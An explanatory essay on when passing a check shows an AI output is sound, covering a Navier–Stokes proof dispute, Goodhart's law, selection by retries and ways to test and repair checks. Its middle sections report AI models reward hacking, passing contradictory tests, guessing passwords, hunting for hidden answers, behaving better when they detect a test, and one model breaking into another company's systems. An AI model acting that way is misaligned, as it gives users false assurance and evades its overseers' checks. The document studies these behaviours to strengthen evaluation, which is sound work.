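Both sides of the September disagreement had a good case. Fefferman's statement had been public since 2000, so anyone who objected to the force had 26 years to ask for a change, and it would have been unfair to change the conditions of the prize after someone had met them. But the experts who wanted the unforced answer weren't making a new demand, since they had been leaving out the force before OpenAI used it. For a while, the stated conditions had been met but the unforced problem was still open.

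### Solving problems and understanding them

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) appeared three days after OpenAI's announcement. It contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, including Terence Tao. The signatories go further than the critics of the force, writing that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for "conceptual understanding and insight". It used to be a good proxy because a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified, ideally until students could learn them from a textbook. The declaration warns that AI solutions often arrive in a rush, with no time to isolate the new methods or write them up properly.

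Tao's post of November lists three results in order of how well people had "digested" them, and all three have proofs in Lean:

| Result | What people could read |
|---|---|
| Unforced blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction | A proof written for human readers |
| Unforced blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations | A paper with a clear general strategy that still needed a proper write-up |
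| The generalized Riemann hypothesis, which has important consequences for prime numbers | Only an enormous Lean proof |

A proof checker gives all three the same verdict, and they are equally good for finding out whether the statements are true. But a reader who wants to know why they are true would learn far more from the Euler paper than from the Lean file. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians weren't learning much from OpenAI's proof either.

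Not all mathematicians agree that understanding is the goal. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), another Fields medallist, describes a spectrum between mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that, and those who mainly want to understand and see problems as the means. Gowers first described this spectrum in an essay 25 years earlier, so neither attitude is a reaction to AI. He worries that the declaration presents one of them as the right one. But he agrees that people learn from working on problems, and recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. The attempt failed, but it led him to a discovery about sequences that made later lessons much easier to understand. A proof from an AI system can't replace that benefit, even if the proof is correct.

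Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the meaning of "understanding" to change. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen points out that mathematicians have added symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs to the geometric constructions they began with. They also accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb fully. If Nguyen is right, mathematicians will work out what they want from AI-written proofs partly through experience with them. There are already signs of this. Before the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said in the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math’s Biggest Conference* (2026) that mathematicians should be "more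 explicitly aware of all the broader goals of mathematics". When people had to understand a problem to solve it, mathematicians had less need to say whether solving or understanding mattered more.

The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) gives a reason to doubt that people will find better purposes without effort. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, he argues that nobody can work out what they need to know if they lack crucial understanding. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn what they want by looking at outputs. The people who graded lists of names could see at a glance what was wrong with them and change their criteria, but mathematicians have little to react to in a huge file of Lean code until somebody has worked out how the proof goes.

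### Whose purpose counts

One output can serve some people's purposes and fail others'. OpenAI's September proof is an example:

| Purpose | Did the proof serve it? |
|---|---|
| To meet the official statement of the prize problem | Yes |
| To find out whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force | No |
| To help mathematicians understand blowup | Not much in the first weeks |
| To measure what an AI system can do | Yes |

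The declaration accuses AI companies of pursuing the last of these at the expense of mathematics. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI describes empowering scientists to advance research as a major goal of its work. Given that goal, it matters to OpenAI, too, whether scientists can learn from the proof.

Stanislav Smirnov, one of the signatories, says in an interview in 中国新闻周刊's *数学在被毁灭？* ("Is mathematics being destroyed?", 2026) that people must first ask why society supports mathematical research. Friends had compared mathematicians who complain about AI to labourers who complain about an excavator. Smirnov prefers to imagine the excavator at an archaeological site, where it digs faster than the workers but may destroy what they are looking for. Even then, the excavator would fulfil a contract that required only a hole.

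With most outputs, the requester decides the purpose and can give up its own needs, but not those of others. Suppose a hospital's billing office orders an AI system to write discharge summaries, and tests only whether each summary contains the right billing codes. A summary that omits a patient's allergy can pass the test and serve the billing office well, but the nurse who uses it next and the patient it describes never agreed to that test. Similarly, under contract law, two parties can settle most things between themselves but can't cancel what they owe to other people.

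This doesn't give everyone affected a veto. The nurse may want a short list, while the patient wants a full explanation in plain language. A rubric can give points for both, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and people who disagree about the purpose will disagree about the weights too. The hospital can at least say exactly which needs its test covers. A pass supports the claim that a summary is ready for billing, but not that it is safe for treating the patient.

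## Outputs that were selected or trained to pass

A hospital that checks only the billing codes in its discharge summaries may still get good summaries, as long as whoever writes them is trying to describe the patient. The writer will mention an allergy because a nurse needs to know about it. The hospital might instead have an AI system write fifty versions of each summary and keep the one with the best codes, or train the system on its scores in the billing test. Neither process favours a summary that mentions the allergy, so passing the same test is then weaker evidence that the summary is good.

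### The competent programmer

Early theorists of software testing assumed the more favourable case. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues asked when a finite set of tests could justify calling a program correct, and excluded "pathological" programs. A program isn't pathological if a competent programmer who understood the task wrote it. They assumed that such a program, if wrong, is "close" to a correct one. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) added the *coupling effect*, the claim that tests which uncover simple errors are often good at uncovering much more complex ones. A tester who accepts both ideas can concentrate on simple errors.

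Likely mistakes in a function meant to square a number include returning x + x or x³. Tests on 0, 1, 2 and 3 catch both. They don't catch a program that only looks up stored answers for those four inputs, but no competent programmer would write that by accident.

The assumption can hold for AI outputs too. The torn reads in Jitskit's key-value store came from an ordinary timing mistake that people also make. The store that kept no data wasn't close to a working database, and the agents selected it because it ran faster on the benchmark. Krentsel and colleagues use the term *reward hacking* only for this second kind of failure, where a search selects an output because it benefits from a requirement gap or an environment gap. They point out that this needs no intention to deceive. A cleaning robot that earns points for collecting dust may tip the dust out and collect it again simply because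 that scores well.

Some cases are hard to classify. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent working on Carbon, a date library. The agent noticed that the tests set certain conversion factors to their default values and expected calendar arithmetic, so it wrote a special branch for that situation. Because the agent used the tests to decide what the code should do, passing them is little evidence that the code is right anywhere else, though the patch may be right for every user.

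### Retrying until something passes

Selection can make a pass weaker evidence that an output is sound, even if every output is an honest attempt. Suppose a company gives an AI system 1,000 tasks. Each attempt has a 90% chance of being sound on the 500 easy tasks and a 1% chance on the 500 hard ones. The check passes every sound output and 5% of unsound ones. The company retries each task until an output passes or the task reaches its attempt limit.

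| Attempts allowed per task | Sound outputs accepted | Unsound outputs accepted | Unsound share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 455 | 27 | 6% |
| 2 | 502 | 51 | 9% |
| 10 | 536 | 193 | 27% |
| No limit | 581 | 419 | 42% |

The check is equally good in every row. Easy tasks pass almost at once, so most of the extra attempts go to hard tasks, where an output that passes is usually unsound. An output that passed on the first attempt has about a 94% chance of being sound. One that passed on the tenth almost certainly belongs to a hard task and has only about a 17% chance of being sound. The number of attempts is therefore useful evidence, and a report that gives only the pass omits it. If an unsound output costs the company as much as a sound one earns, the company does best to stop after two attempts, even if attempts are free.

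In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) generated at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task, accepted those that passed the original tests, and then ran the much larger EvalPlus suite on them. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger suite more often. Retrying until a program passes can't raise a model's accuracy above the share of its passing programs that are correct. If a stronger model's accuracy in a single attempt is higher than that share, the weaker model can't match it, however many times it retries.

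When Stroebl and colleagues penalized each false acceptance, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. The wrongly accepted programs were also less readable than the correct ones. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old, and the tasks were single functions, so the exact numbers no longer matter much. The ceiling still applies to any check that sometimes passes unsound outputs, because it follows from the probability formula.

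A proof checker avoids the ceiling almost entirely, at least for the requirement as stated, because it hardly ever accepts a false proof. Someone can let an AI system retry a million times and still trust the proof that passes. But retries also give the system more chances to find a flaw in the statement itself. The proof system h1 refuted the faulty Lean statement of the Poincaré conjecture this way.

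### Training on a faulty check

Developers also use checks to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely. If the check rewards an unsound shortcut, the model may learn to use it on other tasks too.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes some training tasks that asked the model to use a computer showing a login screen but gave it no password. Guessing a common password could still earn the reward, so the training encouraged guessing. Anthropic then tested its models on other computer tasks that lacked a password, in environments that hadn't had this problem during training. Every model tried to guess or otherwise obtain a login in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious in about 20% of runs. Anthropic concludes that the habit had spread from the faulty tasks.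 But the test compared only Anthropic's own production models, and all of them did it, so the test can't show how much of the habit came from those tasks.

Anthropic then audited all its computer-use training environments. About half either rewarded such shortcuts or made them easy to take, and Anthropic removed those from future training until it could improve them. It had tested the environments before using them, but partly with older models that weren't capable enough to find the shortcuts. A check that stopped nearly all of one model's unsound outputs may therefore accept many from its successor.

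### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular form in 1997, that a measure which becomes a target is no longer a good measure.

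Goodhart's law was originally that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. For checks, the regularity is that outputs which pass are mostly sound. People may have measured this on outputs whose makers weren't aiming at the check, and it can fail once people select or train outputs to pass, though it doesn't always. If an engineer generates a million designs for an 8-bit adder and keeps one that passes on every pair of inputs, that design will add correctly.

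David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways for the regularity to break down in 2018:

- *Regressional*: a score depends partly on luck, so the highest scorers include the luckiest. Retrying on hard tasks has this effect.
- *Extremal*: the score and the goal go together over the usual range but not at the extremes. Faster databases may generally be better engineered, but a database can be fastest of all by storing nothing.
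- *Causal*: raising the score doesn't bring about the goal. Thorough legal memos tend to be long, but padding a memo doesn't make it thorough.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with a different aim exploits the measure, such as a supplier who writes a program only to get through the customer's tests.

### An objective that leaves something out

Goodhart's law doesn't predict how much harm an incomplete measure will do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about the size of that harm in a simplified model. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, increasing one attribute requires reducing another. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of the attributes and keeps changing the world to score higher on it.

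Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle to a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase something in the objective, so the state wouldn't be final.

Whether this is a disaster depends on how low the missing attributes can go, and the second theorem states when it is. The theorem requires that, for every level of value u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the person is *compact*. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and some missing attribute can fall far enough, then for any incomplete objective and any u, however low, the robot eventually brings the person's value down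 to u or below. Compactness is also necessary for this guarantee. It typically holds when each attribute has diminishing returns, meaning that the more of something there is, the less the person values getting more of it.

Suppose an AI agent has 10 hours to improve a program. It spends x hours on speed and y hours on making the code easy to maintain, so x + y ≤ 10. The result is worth √x + √y to the programmer, but the check measures only speed. The agent has already spent two hours on each.

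| Hours on speed (x) | Hours on maintainability (y) | Value, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the agent uses spare time, and both the score and the value rise. After (8, 2) no spare time is left, so the agent can gain speed only by giving up maintainability, and the value falls. The best division, (5, 5), is worth 4.47. A programmer who compared speed with value during the first six hours would have found a perfect relationship between them and no reason to worry.

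Even (10, 0) is better than the starting point, because y can't fall below zero. The theorem's harsher conclusion requires something that can get much worse. Suppose the agent could also gain time by damaging the existing code, so that y could be negative, and each unit below zero reduced the value to the programmer by one unit. The point x = 100, y = −90 would satisfy x + y ≤ 10, but its value would be 10 − 90 = −80.

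Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to forbid the robot to change anything the objective omits. In the example, y would stay at 2 and the agent would stop at (8, 2), which is worth 4.24. But a designer who can't list the missing attributes will find it hard to protect them. The second is to revise the objective at regular intervals. At (8, 2) an extra hour on maintainability is worth twice as much as one on speed, so the programmer should now measure maintainability, and stop at (5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions increase value if the robot doesn't waste resources, each new objective contains what the person currently cares about most, and the robot doesn't go too far between revisions. If the robot might waste resources, the only way to be sure of losing nothing is to switch it off at once.

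The model fits some checks better than others. It assumes that the robot keeps trying to raise a score, but a test suite with a fixed pass mark gives no further reward once a program passes. Jitskit's agents had to pass correctness tests and maximize speed, which had no upper limit. The model also assumes that the attributes compete. If a better algorithm makes a program both faster and simpler, optimizing for speed helps maintainability too.

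*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small error in a reward can cause severe failure. In its example, an agent can earn a large reward M by reaching a goal, but must then wait a very long time before earning more. The designer mistakenly adds a reward of M/20 for being at a stepping stone on the way to the goal. The agent earns more on average by staying at the stepping stone forever, so it never reaches the goal. The example is specially constructed, so it doesn't show that small reward errors usually cause severe failure.

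### How often models pass tests against the evident intention

How often current models do this depends heavily on the conditions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured it by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task description. For instance, if the right answer was 2, a changed test might require 3. The agents were instructed to follow the description, so any pass meant that an agent had followed the tests instead.

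With one changed test per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible versions of SWE-bench tasks, which involve whole software projects, but only 2.9% of those that asked for a single function. In another version of the benchmark, the suite contained both the right test and a contradictory one. The following rates are for that version:

| Change in conditions | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
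| Stricter instructions, single functions | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, whole projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, whole projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, whole projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, whole projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Under the loosest instructions, the model had to both follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that passed had arguably just chosen between two conflicting orders. But the pass rates for GPT-5 and o3 stayed above 85% on single functions when the instructions no longer required passing. Under the strictest instructions, the model was to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The option to ask for a human helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than it helped OpenAI's models.

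These aren't rates for ordinary work, where most tests match the task and an honest solution can pass. The models are also from 2025. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives newer figures for impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview took a shortcut on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when the instructions discouraged shortcuts. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

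In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested recent models on 20 difficult tasks from large projects such as Linux, after removing every copy of the solution from the environment. Nearly every model still went looking for an answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest tasks and rarely on easy ones. The exact extent of this behaviour is uncertain, because some of what Gui counts, such as listing the installed libraries, is something a programmer might do for ordinary reasons. The link with difficulty matters when interpreting a pass. Solving an easy task is usually the simplest way to pass, but an honest attempt at a hard one will probably fail, which makes a shortcut more attractive. People are also most likely to be impressed by a pass on a hard task.

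An attempt to cheat doesn't always succeed. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, counts attempts and successes separately. For example, an agent may weaken a test, but if the grading software restores the original before running it, the change doesn't affect the score. In Anthropic's data for Mythos 5.1, attempts were far more common than successes. On training environments shared with other recent models, a classifier flagged attempts to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task in 20 to 28% of episodes, depending on the model, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. On a large family of coding environments, such an attempt earned a reward in only about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12 to 0.44% for earlier models.

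The 0.06% does not measure the rate of false acceptance, because it leaves out programs that fit the visible tests too closely without using outside information, as well as ordinary mistakes that the tests miss. The rate was also much higher in other conditions. On new computer-use tasks designed to reveal the shortcuts that training had rewarded, Mythos 5.1 took them about 15% of the time.

### Models that recognize a test

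Tests for cheating are also checks, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results from a benchmark that deliberately offers models a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut about 10% of the time on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, took it about 30% of the time. When peralice added a sentence to one environment telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

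If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, tests will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had influenced a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

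OpenAI's newest figures need the same caution. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, one of its models broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face while looking for the test's reference solutions. OpenAI then built an evaluation to check whether a model would go beyond its authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI warned in a later addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

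### Hidden tests and real improvement

Much of this is avoidable. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell nearly to zero. Performance on the original tasks also fell, probably in part because the tests contain details that the task descriptions leave out. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of the legitimate performance while preventing one kind of cheating.

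Krentsel and colleagues recommend reserving some inputs solely for the final evaluation. Hiding the tests isn't enough if their results still guide the search. A company that runs a hundred versions of a program on hidden tests and keeps the highest-scoring one has selected for performance on those tests, even though no agent saw them. Passing them then has the same weakness as passing any other tests used to select the output.

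Optimizing for a check can also make outputs better. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback that helps an agent find a gap can also speed up real improvement, but they don't measure this. Zhong and colleagues found both effects when they let agents submit several times and learn which tests had failed. Averaged over all models, the pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on impossible ones. Some of the gain on ordinary tasks may also have come from shortcuts.

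Evidence from outside the tests is more convincing. The maintainers in METR's study accepted more patches from newer models. Their verdicts weren't part of the benchmark, so the improvement can't have come only from fitting its tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that among programs that passed the same weak tests, those written by stronger models were more often correct. Search against a very reliable check has also produced real results, such as h1's proofs for open problems in *Formal Conjectures*.

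Researchers can look for both effects in a single training run by using two checks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which models earn rewards for passing a check with known weaknesses, while a stricter check audits their programs without affecting the reward. If both pass rates rise during training, the model is solving more tasks. If only the weak check's pass rate rises, the model is learning to exploit that check.

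## Testing the checks and revising them

People who rely on a check can test and repair it. The hospital that tests only the billing codes in its discharge summaries could find out how often that test accepts a summary that puts a patient at risk, and then change the test. A sensible order is to write down what the output is for, try the check on outputs already known to be good or bad, review a sample of the outputs that passed, and revise whatever turns out to be wrong.

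### What would make a passing output unacceptable

It helps to state the purpose before looking at the checks, because someone who starts from the checks can easily end up describing what they already cover. The hospital might write that the next nurse or doctor must be able to treat the patient safely using the summary. The staff can then list summaries they would refuse to use whatever the score, such as one that:

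- leaves out an allergy
- gives ten times the right dose
- describes a different patient
- reports a test that nobody carried out

The list will be incomplete, but each entry suggests a way to test the check. Krentsel and colleagues recommend using adversarial reviewers to extend the list. These reviewers try to design an output that meets the stated requirements but defeats their purpose. For a key-value store, a reviewer might ask how a program could return the right values without storing them.

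In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) propose that a person approve a "Verification Contract" before any code exists. The contract breaks each requirement into claims that a test could refute. For example, "a user can read only the documents they own" becomes several claims, including that no request by one user ever returns another's document, whether through search, a list or an export. The contract also records open questions, such as whether an administrator may read everything, so that the builder doesn't guess the answers. The paper's experiment didn't use contracts, so it can't show whether they help.

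### Wrong outputs that should fail, right ones that should pass

The hospital can now take twenty good summaries, delete the allergy from each, and run the check. A check that protects patients should reject all twenty, but the billing test would accept them. The staff should also try good summaries in an unusual form, such as with the allergy in a sentence instead of a table. If the check rejects those, it is too strict.

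Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, did this for 17,861 test suites used to train coding agents. Every suite had already met the usual entry standard, which is that it fails on the original code and passes on the reference solution. That standard involves only two versions of the program. An AI judge therefore wrote further patches for each task, some plausible but wrong and others right but different from the reference, and ran the suite on them. It found 30.0% of the suites too loose, because a wrong patch passed, and 17.6% too strict, because a right one failed. Three of the cases were:

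| Task | The judge's patch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make an image library invert black-and-white images | Returns the image unchanged (wrong) | Passes |
| Rename a class from EnumMeta to EnumType | Adds the new name as an alias and renames nothing (wrong) | Passes |
| Add a missing option to a program's help text | Adds it to the text that the program prints (right) | Fails, because the test wants a function to return the text |

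The 30.0% is the share of suites that accept at least one plausible wrong patch, not the share of passing patches that are wrong. It may be too low, because the judge can miss a shortcut, or too high, because a language model classified patches as wrong and nobody independently reran the patches it described.

Testing a check for only one kind of error can make it worse. An auditor who looks only for wrong outputs that pass will keep making the check stricter and never notice the good outputs it starts to reject. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that earlier filters for training tasks mostly screened for the opposite problem, tests that demand too much. In one collection, Scale-SWE, a model wrote each task description from its tests, so that the description would mention whatever the tests required. These descriptions needed fewer corrections than those in another collection, but 35.5%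 of Scale-SWE's test suites were too loose, compared with 21.8% in the other collection.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) gives a test suite credit for a task only if the suite reproduces the reported problem, rejects every wrong patch and accepts every right one. If credit depended only on rejecting wrong patches, a suite that rejected every patch would get a perfect score.

### Looking for faults in outputs that passed

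Wrong outputs written in advance may not resemble those an AI system produces. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with patches that have already passed the existing checks. An AI agent splits the task description into separate requirements, reads the patch, and writes a test for any requirement the patch seems to violate. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent must then decide, without using the reference solution as evidence, whether the task description requires the tested behaviour.

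This procedure refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%). In one case, the task required a compressed snapshot to be smaller than another. The patch cut the end off the compressed data, which made the file unusable but satisfied a test that only compared lengths. The procedure refuted 43.5% of passing patches on DeepSWE, a benchmark with tests written by hand to avoid such weaknesses.

On SWE-bench Verified, however, the share was only 7.6%, while the SWE-PROOF audit overturned 31.5% of another agent's passing patches on the same benchmark. The audits covered different agents and used different rules for what counts as a requirement. Yao and colleagues don't count a patch as wrong because of behaviour that the task description leaves unclear. Both audits found patches that had been wrongly accepted, but neither percentage describes the benchmark alone.

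Yao and colleagues also report that the audit lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. They examined only patches that had passed, so the audit could only lower the rate. If the original tests also rejected some sound patches, the true rate is higher than 33.2%.

### Mutation testing

Programmers can test a check by systematically producing wrong outputs for it to catch. In *mutation testing*, they make many copies of a working program, each with one small deliberate fault, and run the test suite on every copy. These copies are called *mutants*, and the suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

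Suppose a function should return "yes" for anyone aged 18 or over. One mutant replaces "at least 18" with "more than 18". Tests on ages 5 and 30 run all of the code and pass on both versions, so they don't kill the mutant. A test on age 18 would kill it, so the surviving mutant shows the tester which case to add.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents write tests. It used detailed specifications for 165 applications and an average of 74 mutants for each, which are versions of the program that each break one requirement. The agents saw only the specifications. Claude Opus 5 did best. 96.1% of its tests were valid, meaning they passed on the reference program, but they caught only 55.5% of the mutants. When the same model wrote the applications instead, its programs passed 91.8% of the reference tests. One mutant ignored every file after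 the first when a user supplied several, so one agent's test with two files caught it but another agent's test with one file didn't.

A long list of valid, passing tests can therefore make a program seem more thoroughly tested than it is. The mutation score is a better guide, but it has limits. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them, and *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) notes that no general procedure can identify them all. People have to review the surviving mutants, and *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) argues that this review time often matters more than the resources needed to generate mutants. The same paper found that a language model produces subtler and more useful mutants when it can read the existing tests.

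Mutants also differ only slightly from a correct program, so a test suite could reject every mutant and still accept a key-value store that keeps no data. The list of unacceptable outputs helps cover such cases. Mutation works on outputs other than code too. For example, deleting an allergy from a good medical summary or multiplying a dose by ten creates a mutant. For a formal statement, failed attempts to prove simple facts about its definitions can similarly expose an error.

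### Reviewing a random sample

Adding deliberate faults tests a check only on problems that somebody has thought of. To find others, the hospital staff can read a random sample of the summaries that passed with their purpose in mind, preferably without seeing how the check scored them.

Suppose they read 60 summaries and find that 15 are unsound. The best estimate is that 25% of all accepted summaries are unsound, but a different sample would have given a somewhat different number. If the true share is r, the typical random error in a sample of 60 is √(r(1 − r)/60), and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 times that distance of r. The ends of the 95% interval are therefore the two values of r that satisfy

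|0.25 − r| = 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/60).

The interval for the unsound share runs from about 16% to 37%. Reading four times as many summaries, with the same share unsound, would narrow it to between 20% and 31%. If all 60 summaries had been sound, then by the 3/n rule the unsound share overall could still be up to 5%.

The hospital can act on this result without a precise figure, because even 16% is far too high. A small sample is less useful for finding rare defects. A defect that affects 1 summary in 200 has a 74% chance of not appearing among the 60, so if it is dangerous, the staff should test for it deliberately.

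Reviewers often can't reach a verdict. In the PatchDiff audit, 51 of 77 suspicious patches remained undecided. Dropping the unclear cases would hide this uncertainty. If the hospital's reviewers were unsure about 10 summaries besides the 15 unsound ones, they should report that between 25% and 42% of the sample was unsound, before allowing for sampling error.

Reviewing only the outputs that look suspicious takes less work, but it doesn't give the fault rate for all accepted outputs, and it can miss faults. Wu and colleagues report that 68 of the 877 patches in the PatchDiff audit failed when the auditors ran all of the developers' tests. A separate comparison with the reference solution flagged 260 patches, including only 45 of the 68, so a reviewer who checked just the flagged patches would have missed the other 23.

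A second random sample, drawn from the rejected outputs, shows how often the check makes the opposite mistake.

### The assurance–revision loop

Programmers normally change a program until it passes and leave the tests alone. Krentsel and colleagues put a second cycle around this one, the *assurance–revision loop*, in which people use evidence of failure to change the requirements, the assumed conditions or the check itself. It has five steps:

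1. Keep whatever is needed to reproduce the failure.
2. Work out whether the program, the requirements, the assumptions, the check or a safeguard has to change.
3. Make the changes.
4. Build and test the program again.
5. Release the result gradually, limiting how many people it can affect, with clear conditions for stopping and a tested way to undo the release.

The second step matters because different failures need different repairs. For the discharge summaries, the diagnosis might go like this:

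| What the staff find | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The rules require allergies, but the check only looks for the word "allergy" | Evaluation gap | Compare the summary's allergies with the patient's record |
| The rules never mention allergies | Requirement gap | Add the requirement and a check for it |
| The staff tested typed notes, but many real notes are scanned handwriting | Environment gap | Add scanned notes to the test cases |

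After revising a check, the staff should also run the new version on every summary that the old one accepted, because checking only future summaries would leave earlier errors in patients' records. If the old check accepted 5,000 summaries and a quarter were unsound, about 1,250 unsound summaries are already in those records.

Repairs to a check can also fail. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the maintenance of Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. Some proposed repairs addressed the cause of a defect, but others only removed the symptom, for instance by loosening the pattern that an answer had to match. This is a good reason to put the deliberately wrong and unusual outputs through the checks again after each repair.

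There is some evidence that repairing checks improves results. Liu, Wang and colleagues had an AI agent strengthen the test suites they had found too loose. The reference solution still had to pass, and each new test had to follow from the task description or the software's established public behaviour. The agent strengthened 4,909 of 5,351 suites and judged another 281 not to be weak. The researchers then trained two copies of a small model on 4,889 of the tasks, one with the original suites and one with the stronger ones. The model trained with the stronger suites solved more tasks on a separate benchmark in every comparison. At step 200 it solved 59.1%, while the other model never exceeded 55.5% in its first 350 steps. Most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single training run, and the benchmark's own tests are imperfect, but the two models differed only in their training tests.

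### Why people stay in the loop

An AI system could do much of this work, including finding ambiguities, writing test cases and sorting reports of failures, but Krentsel and colleagues want people to make the consequential decisions, for several reasons. People often recognize unacceptable behaviour more easily than they can state a rule against it, so the written requirements don't contain everything they know. A model trained to predict their judgements could match every past decision and still be wrong about a new kind of case. Adding more AI reviewers doesn't solve this if they all read the same incomplete requirements.

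The remaining reason is that the authority to choose between two conflicting requirements belongs to the people responsible for the result. This reason would hold even if an AI system could predict their choice perfectly. The other reasons depend on what AI systems can do, so they may weaken as the systems improve. Krentsel and colleagues expect better agents to resolve common omissions on their own, leaving questions specific to one organization, such as whether a deleted file should stay deleted after someone restores a backup.

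None of this requires a person to review every output. In one example from Krentsel and colleagues, an agent that has handled thousands of refunds under a hundred dollars should ask a person before making its first refund of more than a thousand. If nobody is available to answer, it should take only reversible steps. They also warn that people who see only the rare, difficult cases may lose the practice they need to judge them well.

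### Asking about concrete cases

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that asks people to judge concrete examples before it shows them any code. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder asks the user about the test that most evenly divides the candidates into passes and failures, then discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

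For example, a user might request a function that recognizes "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder prompts the user to say whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the user wants exactly two sequences, they answer no, and TiCoder discards every program that accepts three. The answer also becomes a test for later versions of the function.

In the user study, 15 programmers had to find the one correct program among five, with a different version of the tool for each of three tasks:

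| Help given | Average correctness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Say whether a proposed test is right | 0.84 |
| Supply the right output for a test | 0.64 |

Only the improvement to 0.84 was statistically significant. It came with a lower reported mental workload and no significant change in time. Supplying an output was harder than judging one. In one task, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0 correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3.

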